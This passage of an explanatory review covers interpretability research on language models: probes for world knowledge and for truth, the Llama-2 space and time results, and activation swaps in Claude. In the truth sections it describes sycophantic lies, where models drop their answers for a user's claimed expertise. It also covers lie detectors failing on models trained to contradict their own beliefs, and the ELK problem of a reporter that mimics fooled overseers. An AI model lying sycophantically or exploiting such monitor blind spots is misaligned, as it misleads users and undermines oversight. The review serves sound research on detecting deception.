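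When the model in the study answered wrongly, a decoder trained on the model's final scores for all 25 possible answers did about as well as one trained on the final activation. The right task may still be recoverable from the scores even when a wrong one ranks highest, so the study doesn't show that the right answer was lost between the activation and the output.

### Cities, dates and word associations

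Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for the real world in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They gave Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, the names of tens of thousands of places and historical figures, and trained linear probes to read a place's latitude and longitude or the year a person died. They measured success by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

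A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. On names left out of their training, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of this a far simpler method, static word vectors, could achieve. Each vector is a list of 300 numbers that summarizes which words tend to occur near a given word, and it stays the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so that no network processed the name, and trained the same kind of probe on the same data.

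The word vectors scored 0.50 to 0.59 on coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 on year of death. This is possible because people write differently about different places and periods. For instance, the vectors for places farther east tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for places farther west to the names of American universities. Together, such words carry a good deal of information about longitude.

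Llama-2 still did considerably better. In Barenholtz's own run, its smallest version, with seven billion parameters, scored 0.87 on coordinates and 0.78 on year of death. Averaging the model's input vectors over each name scored only 0.52 to 0.60, so most of the gain came from what its layers computed.

Most of that gain, however, comes from choosing the right country or century. Always guessing the average location for a place's country scores 0.96 on latitude and 0.97 on longitude. Guessing a person's year of death from the century alone scores almost exactly 1, because the data cover nearly 2,800 years. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions of latitude correlated with the truth at only 0.35 (compared with 0.06 for word vectors), and within centuries its predictions of year of death correlated at 0.12. Barenholtz even raised Llama-2's latitude score from 0.88 to 0.93 by replacing each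 prediction with the average prediction for that country, which removes all the probe's information about where in the country a place is.

Some of Llama-2's advantage came from working out who or what a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles.

| Representation | Latitude / longitude (R²) | Median error | Year of death (R²) |
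|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

All rows cover only names that have an article vector, so the scores differ slightly from those above. The article vectors practically matched Llama-2 on year of death. On places, their R² was fairly close to Llama-2's, but their typical error was more than three times as large. The comparison also favours the article vectors, because each is already matched to the correct place, while Llama-2 has to infer which place a name refers to. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names.

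Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. The probes did worse than guessing the average for every representation, including Llama-2's. One might expect a probe that reads real coordinates to work on a new continent.

These results refute an inference that many readers drew from the original paper, that successful decoding on new names shows a model has gone beyond word associations to something like a map. They don't show that Llama-2 has no map, and Barenholtz doesn't claim this. One of the analyses gives some evidence for a map. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a place's country could predict, a new probe ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 thus has some information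 about locations within countries that this test can't trace to static word associations, although richer associations might still explain it. The largest model in the comparison was also small by current standards.

### Replacing a spider with an ant

Word vectors are a useful control for decoding, but only interventions can show whether a model uses what a probe decodes. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a series of such interventions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer, 8, depends on the word "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

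The researchers first looked for "spider" in the activations. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they computed a direction, averaged over 1,000 varied passages, that makes the model more likely to produce that word immediately or later in the text. The activations partway through the model contained a strong "spider" component. This alone would prove little, because an average of the word vectors for "animal", "spins" and "webs" would probably be close to "spider" too.

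They therefore exchanged "spider" for "ant". If h is an activation, s and a are the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in it, and v is the direction for each word, the edited activation is

h′ = h + (s − a)(v_ant − v_spider).

This swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. After the edit, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

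The researchers repeated the test on 50 questions that each required one unspoken step, replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The top answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The "ant" direction might already contain a little of the answer "6", in which case the edit would simply have inserted the answer. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which indicates that the later layers computed the number of legs from the animal.

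The experiment therefore shows that the model uses an internal representation of something the text only describes. It does not show where the information came from. The model presumably learned from text that spiders have eight legs, and the swap worked because its later layers apply what it learned to whichever animal the activations represent. The edits also failed in at least 30% of cases, perhaps partly because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token.

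### Which kind of world model?

Othello-GPT has a static map, because the board can be read from its activations, and changing a square there changes its moves. The taxi network trained on random wandering has one too. Both meet the definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who deliberately leave out the ability to simulate the results of actions. Decoding places and dates from Llama-2 isn't enough by itself to meet it, since this shows only that the information is present. The spider experiment shows that the model uses what it represents, but only one concept at a time, which is much less than a map.

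Only the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games comes close to a globally consistent map. The taxi network has accurate streets but inconsistent routes, and the orbit network has no consistent law of force. For large language models, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "France" with "China" in Claude's activations changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan", as expected if all four answers draw on a shared representation. But in a larger set of replacements covering countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit.

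None of these experiments shows a model using an internal simulator to plan. The taxi network doesn't seem to search for a route before the trip starts. It mostly favours legal turns towards the destination, using an internal compass that Beckmann and colleagues could rotate to send the taxi north or south.

Language models can act as simulators when researchers train them to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to predict what happens after each action in several text-based environments. In a simulated household, where an agent might open a drawer or move an object, both models predicted the exact next description more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without this training, was right 77% of the time when given three examples.

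Small errors could still ruin a long plan, so the researchers had AI agents complete whole tasks inside the simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. With one of the simulators, replayed household plans succeeded 96% as often as plans the agents made in the real environment. For an online shop, where a search can return almost anything, the figure was 67%. At least in the household, these models behave as the most demanding definition requires, but the study didn't test whether they keep an inner map of the rooms.

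## Is there an inner signal for true and false?

A model could represent cities, game boards and spiders without representing whether a sentence describes them correctly. But there is some reason to expect it to represent truth as well. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* that the truth of a statement affects what people write next. A text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to explain that people once believed this, while a text that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model that distinguishes true statements from false ones can therefore better predict what follows.

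In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps. It took much longer to learn to separate true from false statements along a direction in its activations, which improved its predictions of later tokens. So next-token prediction can produce a truth direction without any reward for honesty, at least in a toy network.

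### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell looked for such a signal in two of Meta's models, OPT-6.7B and Llama-2-7B. They collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They generated most of these from tables, for example by pairing hydrogen with its own atomic number for a true statement or another element's number for a false one. They then trained a small neural network on the models' activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about particular topics.

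At each model's best layer, this classifier averaged 71% accuracy for OPT and 83% for Llama-2, where guessing would average 50%. When OPT was given a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a sentence was true, its accuracy was about 54%. The probability a model assigns to a sentence as text is also an unreliable guide to its truth, because it depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times higher than "The world is round and rotates", while the classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%.

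The classifier did less well on sentences that OPT had written itself. It labelled too many of them true, and its accuracy on a set of 245, about half of which were true, was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a higher cutoff, which raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71%. The classifier ranked the new sentences better than it labelled them, because its original cutoff didn't carry over to them. The same problem recurs in later work.

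### A direction from two averages

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had several layers of its own, so it was not as simple as a probe should be. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a much simpler probe on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It takes five steps:

1. Write true and false statements to a fixed template, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan".
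2. Run each statement through the model and record the activation at one layer, over the closing full stop.
3. Average the activations of the true statements, then those of the false ones. The truth direction is the difference, θ = μ_true − μ_false.
4. Score any activation h by its position along that direction, s(h) = θ · (h − m), where m is the average of all the activations. With zero as the cutoff, a positive score means "true".
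5. Test the probe on a different subject, such as the meanings of Spanish words.

Averaging largely cancels whatever distinguishes Paris from other cities and leaves what distinguishes true statements from false ones. Reading at the full stop helps because it is the same token in every statement. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) tried a similar method on six small models without reading at the full stop. Before the first layer, the average AUROC was 0.534 instead of 0.5 because the identity of the last word leaked into the measurement.

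Marks and Tegmark also found evidence that activations at the full stop affect the model's answer. They gave the model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", asked it to label the statement true or false, and replaced its activations one at a time with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Replacements at the end of the statement, including at the full stop, moved the answer towards "TRUE".

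In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified translations of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two sets of sentences share almost no wording, so the result is hard to explain by a common surface pattern.

Marks and Tegmark used negated statements to check whether the probes were just detecting likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. The correlation between likelihood and truth was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and 0.85 for affirmative ones. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of this kind, while the truth probes did well, so the truth probes detect more than how probable the text is.

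The direction also affected the model's output. The researchers took a truth direction from statements about cities and added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model calls false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction scored 0.85 for this change and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction fitted by logistic regression, which classified statements about equally well, scored only 0.33 and 0.52. The direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 even though it classified truth poorly, which is harder to interpret.

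### What the word "not" does

A few months earlier, two philosophers had found a basic failure in this kind of probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for a Llama model with 30 billion parameters and tested them on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of six classifiers did worse than chance. Training on the affirmative versions of the test sentences, together with 550 labelled negations from another subject, did not help much. (They also tried a method that uses no labels, only the consistency between a statement and its negation, and it did little better than guessing.)

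*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, their shorter account of the work, lists other properties that such a probe might have learned, including "true and contains no negation". That property can't fully explain worse-than-chance accuracy, because a probe for it would call every negated sentence false and be right about half the time. To do worse than chance, a probe has to respond to something whose correlation with truth reverses when "not" is added. Marks and Tegmark suggest one candidate: whether the things named in the sentence are closely associated, as Beijing and China are.

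Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the reversal by describing each activation as a sum of parts:

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p, the polarity, is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in every case. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

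Suppose the two directions are at right angles and t_P is twice as long as t_G. Four sentences about Australia then have these coordinates and scores:

| Sentence | Along t_G | Along t_P | Score from a probe trained on the affirmative pair | Score from a probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital. (true) | +1 | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| Sydney is the capital. (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
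| Sydney is not the capital. (true) | +1 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Canberra is not the capital. (false) | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

Training a probe on only the two affirmative sentences gives the direction (1, 2), up to a constant factor. Each sentence's score is then its first coordinate plus twice its second, which classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negations incorrectly. With all four sentences, the polarity parts cancel, so the true sentences average to (1, 0) and the false ones to (−1, 0). This leaves the general direction, which classifies all four correctly.

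Real models behave much like this. Vicidomini fitted a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, using affirmative sentences. Its AUROC was 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated sentences above true ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated sentences.

When Bürger and colleagues trained their probe for Llama-3-8B on both affirmative and negated statements, it was about 94% accurate on topics it had not seen. Ordinary logistic regression did equally well on these topics, so the variety of the training sentences mattered more than the method. The new method had a clearer advantage in detecting role-play lies, such as those of an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. It classified 104 clear-cut lies and honest replies with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. But its accuracy was only 75% on sentences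 joined by "and" or "or".

Two directions also don't capture all of the signal. After Bürger and colleagues removed both from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. Some of the information about truth seems to be topic-specific.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) argue that the two-dimensional picture describes one stage of the model's computation. Bürger and colleagues had examined a single layer, the twelfth of 32. Poulis and colleagues calculated how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained at every layer of a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they were equal, at about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated.

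In the table of sentences about Australia, a probe trained on affirmative sentences gives a negated true sentence a score of |t_G|² − |t_P|², so it works when t_G is longer than t_P and fails when t_P is longer. Poulis and colleagues found both outcomes. Probes from layers 4 to 10 classified almost all affirmative sentences correctly and almost all negated ones incorrectly, while probes from the middle layers classified both kinds well. This can't fully explain the original failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from the last layers of an older and larger model.

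### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Statements about cities and Spanish words are a narrow sample of what can be true or false. In February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides");
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as a valid chain of implications;
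- fictional, such as who carried the Ring to Mordor;
- ethical, meaning whether people generally recognize a described action as right.

Probes trained on any one kind of statement scored above 0.95 AUROC on new examples of that kind and transferred well to the other four. The results for fictional and ethical statements are striking because no fact about the physical world makes those statements true.

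The researchers then tested the probes on two kinds of lie. For sycophantic lies, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions with nothing else in the prompt, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and named an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its first answer for the user's. They compared each lie with a case that had the same question and biography but a different suggested answer, where the model kept its first answer. Counting the switch as a lie assumes that the first answer is what the model "believes", and a critic could reply that giving weight to someone who claims expertise is sometimes reasonable.

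For expectation-inverted lies, the researchers put the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before ordinary true and false statements. They counted the true statements as the lies because the user now expects falsehoods.

The probes that had transferred well scored about 0.55 on both sets, barely better than guessing. On the inverted set, a probe that responded only to literal truth would rank the "lies" above the "honest" falsehoods every time and score close to 0. The instruction to be dishonest must therefore have changed the activations enough to disrupt the signal, but not enough to reverse it fully.

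A single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one domain miss it, much as probes trained on affirmative sentences do. They propose that models have truth directions ranging from ones that work everywhere to ones that work in a single domain. To isolate the narrow ones, they erased the general directions and trained new probes on what was left. These probes were accurate on their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

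The joint probe's success doesn't show that it would detect an unfamiliar kind of lie. The researchers tested it on new examples from domains it had already seen, and they warn about this limitation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) supports their warning. Across 31 open models with two billion to a trillion parameters, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt had induced the lie. But every activation-based detector did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they apparently believed.

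Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer, though not from the ordinary angle between their directions. An activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, but the activations in the study varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and differences between probes along the others hardly affect their scores. The researchers therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

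similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. The close fit is unsurprising, because the formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two truth directions can therefore be nearly at right angles and still classify most sentences alike.

### Before and after post-training

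Post-training seems to be partly responsible for the difference between how models represent sycophantic lies and other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual and fictional statements and similar material, excluding ethical statements, and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the post-trained versions. Qwen models showed a similar drop.

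Post-training appears to make models represent sycophantic answers less like other false statements. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why assistants are more sycophantic than base models. The evidence is a correlation between two effects of the same training, and showing that one causes the other would require an intervention. Even in base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection.

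They did intervene on the directions themselves, in the 8-billion-parameter model. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how steering changed

log P(correct) − log P(wrong).

Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Steering along the sycophancy direction did even more harm. The general direction may hurt because it mixes sycophancy with factual truth.

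These effects were small, and smallest where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Steering mostly made the model more confident in answers it already had right. Marks and Tegmark got much larger effects, but they asked the model to label a statement as true or false, while Ying and colleagues asked it to supply the fact. A direction can strongly influence how a model labels statements without helping it much to find the right answer. As Ying and colleagues suggest, a general direction may therefore be better for monitoring a model than for correcting it.

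### Truths that have to be worked out

Nearly all of these statements concern facts that a model can recall. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements whose truth depends on intermediate steps, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. Each fact is no harder than "The city of Paris is in France", but the model has to combine five of them and keep count.

On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of the same length scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two scored only 0.57. The longer lists therefore carried a usable signal, but in a direction that training on the shorter lists didn't find. With lists of two, the model can check each city directly, and performance began to fall at three, where this shortcut no longer works. In arithmetic, the signal was also strong for sums with one operation and weakened quickly as the researchers added more. It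 appeared in later layers than the signal for facts did. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

It isn't clear how much of this is a limit of truth directions and how much is a limit of the models. The models had between two and nine billion parameters, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether they could answer the questions correctly. If a model can't compute a three-step sum without writing out the steps, it has no internal representation of whether the stated answer is true for a probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, which may have affected the results.

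The wording of the prompt also matters. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the best truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one without the question. Given Ying and colleagues' findings about angles, that alone would prove little, but the probes' accuracy also fell sharply at some layers. The question did help probes trained on sums with two operations transfer to facts about cities. They transferred weakly without it and scored 0.96 with it. Asking for a verdict may make the model represent the two kinds of truth more similarly.

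### Neither true nor false

A probe with two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information either way. Researchers take the labels from maps and reference books, but a model may never have learned some of those facts. In Vicidomini's tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction scored 0.938 on well-known facts. It scored 0.792 on another collection, and when the model was given a sample of facts from that collection to complete, it got only about a third right.

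In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) therefore argue for a third class. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports the statement strongly enough, false if it supports the negation strongly enough, and neither if it supports neither strongly enough. The third class describes the model's knowledge rather than the world, since a city missing from the training data is still in some country.

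Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested three existing kinds of truth probe on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, adding a way for the probes to abstain when confidence was low. The test included statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned about. The probes still frequently classified these statements confidently as true or false instead of abstaining. They even produced confident classifications at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had claimed anything.

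Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose an alternative that examines every token in the statement and combines three probes, one for each class. It was more accurate than the ordinary probes and transferred better to other subjects. Its "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, which they would be if truth and falsehood were two ends of a single scale. Steering along its "true" direction raised the probability of correct completions relative to random ones by almost three times as much as steering along the simple difference of averages did.

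Real statements that a model is unsure about may not resemble these invented ones. The names "Staakess" and "Marbate" are oddly spelled and also have no facts associated with them, so a probe for "neither" might be responding to the spelling.

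## Does that signal follow truth, or something that usually goes with it?

A probe learns whatever best separates the sentences that people labelled true from those they labelled false. In most datasets, the true statements are also more plausible, more familiar in wording, easier for the model to recall, more widely repeated, and closer to what a listener expects. A probe could detect any of these properties instead of truth and still score well. To rule one out, researchers need to test the probe on true statements that lack that property or false statements that have it.

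| What the probe might be reading | A case where it disagrees with truth |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is plausible but false. |
| Familiar wording | "Australia's captial, Canberra is" is strangely written but true. |
| Successful recall | A model strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago and names it as Obama's birthplace. |
| What most people say | "Ostriches bury their heads in sand" is a popular myth. |
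| What the listener expects | Someone who has been told to lie states a fact. |
| What informed people would say | In 1880, physicists agreed that a substance called the aether carries light. |

### Plausibility and familiar wording

Language models do represent plausibility. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared activations for events that are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences in activations between matched sentences to get a direction. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probability the model assigned to them. This held even for pairs with the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the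 teacher".

A probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" could learn partly from how implausible the false sentence is. Plausibility alone can't settle whether a statement is true, because the likely outcome often isn't what happens. A clean test would use true and false statements that are equally plausible.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested familiarity by changing how statements look while keeping their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the results were to a model, they used perplexity:

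PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10.

The study covered ten models and more than 2,000 probes. For each kind of change, the researchers trained new probes on the changed statements, so a drop in the score can't be due only to an old probe failing to transfer. On simple, unaltered statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. The AUROC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell about as fast on exam questions that the model could answer correctly. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the least robust. Negation didn't lower the score of the more flexible type of probe, which suggests that the earlier failures on "not" came from how researchers had trained their probes.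 Translation lowered scores more than perplexity would predict, since translated statements had hardly higher perplexity than the originals.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is tied to surface wording, but two explanations fit their results. The probes might be detecting familiarity, which the changes in wording remove from true and false statements alike. Or they might be detecting truth, but only when the model can identify what a statement is about, which a misspelt name may prevent. Marks and Tegmark's experiment with negated statements favours the second explanation, because their truth probes worked even where the more likely sentence was usually the false one. Under either explanation, a probe's score for an oddly worded sentence isn't very reliable.

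Familiarity also affects how firmly models stick to their answers. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called P-StaT in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* and applied it to 21 open models. They began a prompt with 100 statements, either from fiction (such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") or with invented names (such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They then asked the model whether a real fact was true, false or neither, and counted how many previously accepted facts it now rejected.

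Invented statements led the models to reject more of what they had previously accepted than fiction did. For facts about cities, the median model rejected 51% or 53% of what it had accepted, depending on how the researchers invented the names, compared with 27% after fiction. For word definitions, the figures were 49% or 67%, compared with 34% after fiction.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers labelled the same fictional or invented statements "true" and retrained a truth probe. The new probe rejected fewer than 2% of the facts about cities that the original had accepted, fewer than 4% of those about medicines and fewer than 8% of the definitions. The two experiments aren't comparable, because reading 100 strange statements changes a model's activations and relabelling the probe's training data doesn't. The strange statements may also have led the models to use "true" in an unusual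 sense in that prompt. The probe's low rejection rates therefore don't show that the inner signal is much steadier than the answers, and P-StaT is better evidence about how familiarity affects answers than about what probes detect.

### Recalling a fact and getting it right

A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it draws on a real association between Obama and Chicago. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations distinguish such errors from correct answers. They turned 12,293 facts from the public database Wikidata into sentences to complete, and Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 of them correctly.

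To sort the errors, the researchers blocked later tokens from using information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. They attributed an error to an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. They counted 1,406 such errors. The other 7,381 depended less on the subject, as when a model names some city for a person it knows nothing about.

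They then measured how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error:

| Signal | AUROC, errors without a strong association | AUROC, errors from a strong association |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activation at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

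Page views contain no information about whether a particular answer is correct, but they did almost as well as the activations on errors without a strong association. Much of a probe's success on these errors could therefore come from detecting whether the model knows anything about the subject.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect recall, not truth. Some of the similarity between correct answers and association-driven errors comes from how they sorted the errors, since they selected ones that depended heavily on the subject's name. But the two were also similar in parts of the computation that the sorting didn't use. The activations still did better than chance, at 0.69, so they may reflect more than recall.

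Association-driven errors rose from about 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% of answers about the most popular. The other kind of error was still more common for the most popular subjects, at 34%. After the model was trained to refuse when it would otherwise make an association-driven error, it refused in only 33% of new cases, compared with 82% after the same training for the other kind of error.

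Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that probes get their information either from the question or from the answer itself. They tested 12 models on four sets of questions, with probes that read activations at the key words of the model's answer (such as "Columbia" in the answer to "What is the capital of South Carolina?"). They then blocked information from the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's verdict changed. It changed for some answers, so the probe had relied on the question in those cases. For the other answers the verdict stayed the same, and the probe's estimates barely moved even when the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone.

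The route that doesn't need the question is hard to interpret as a signal of truth, because whether an answer like "Columbia" is right depends on the question. Unless the answer restates the question, a probe whose output stays the same when the question is removed can't be measuring whether the answer fits. It may be responding to how typical or specific the answer looks.

This route was more common for obscure subjects, while probes relied more on the question for well-known ones. But Cheang and colleagues found association-driven errors most often with well-known subjects, so neither route reliably indicates truth. Both can still help catch errors. When Luo and colleagues adjusted their detector to the route in use, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B on one set of questions rose from 0.89 to 0.94.

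### What the listener expects

Ying and colleagues used statements from a speaker told to be dishonest to separate truth from the listener's expectation, since the listener expects falsehoods. They tested existing probes on these statements and also trained a new probe on them, with the true statements labelled as lies. They then tested the new probe on ordinary statements. If it had learned only whether a statement violates expectations, it should have transferred almost perfectly, because people normally expect the truth. If it had learned only literal truth, it should have ranked nearly every ordinary true-false pair backwards, for an AUROC close to 0. The AUROC was about 0.28, which suggests that the probe had learned mostly literal truth, mixed with something else.

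The probe trained on all the domains together also did well on these statements. To do so, it had to classify true statements as lies when the listener expected falsehoods. It may therefore detect something closer to honesty than to truth.

### What people believe

Researchers can use common misconceptions to separate truth from popular opinion, because experts know the answer and many other people don't. TruthfulQA, one of the collections Haller and colleagues used, consists of questions about such misconceptions. Their probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.75 on every collection in its original wording, including TruthfulQA. The probes must therefore have detected something besides what most people say.

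The signal could follow wording instead of truth, because a true answer to a question about a myth often denies something. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which tries to remove such clues from tests of truthfulness, requires false answers to contain exactly two negation words and one hedge. The false answers must not negate the myth itself, because a sentence like "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" would be true.

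The hardest alternative to rule out is that the signal follows the model's prediction of what informed people would say. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its developers train a second program, the reporter, to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People who watch the video supply the correct answers for training.

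The reporter could learn either to translate what the system represents about the vault or to predict what people watching the video would answer. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the first kind of reporter answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the second answers "yes". Training can't favour the first kind, because the people providing the answers would be fooled by the picture.

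Truth probes face the same problem. Let T(s) be whether a sentence s is true, and C(s) whether informed people would call it true. Researchers take their labels from informed people, so the label is C(s). A probe that reads C perfectly matches every label, while one that reads T perfectly is marked wrong wherever T and C differ.

Suppose physicists in 1880 had trained a language model on all the text then available and wanted to choose between two truth probes. Most physicists at the time believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the luminiferous aether, much as sound travels through air. Physicists no longer believe the aether exists.

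| Sentence | Is it true? | Label in 1880 | Probe that reads truth | Probe that reads informed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels faster than sound. | Yes | True | True | True |
| The Sun orbits the Earth. | No | False | False | False |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. | No | True | False | True |

Suppose nineteenth-century physicists had tested two probes on three sentences, one of which said that light travels through an aether. They would have labeled that sentence true. By their labels, a probe that reads informed opinion would get all three right and a probe that reads truth would get only two, so they would have kept the wrong probe. The aether sentence can't distinguish the probes in a model trained today, because informed people now reject it and both probes would call it false. The test needs a sentence that informed people now get wrong, and nobody can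 label such a sentence correctly until someone discovers the mistake. Researchers could wait for experts to change their minds about something, then test a model whose training ended before the change. They would still have to show that the model had enough evidence to reach the right answer.

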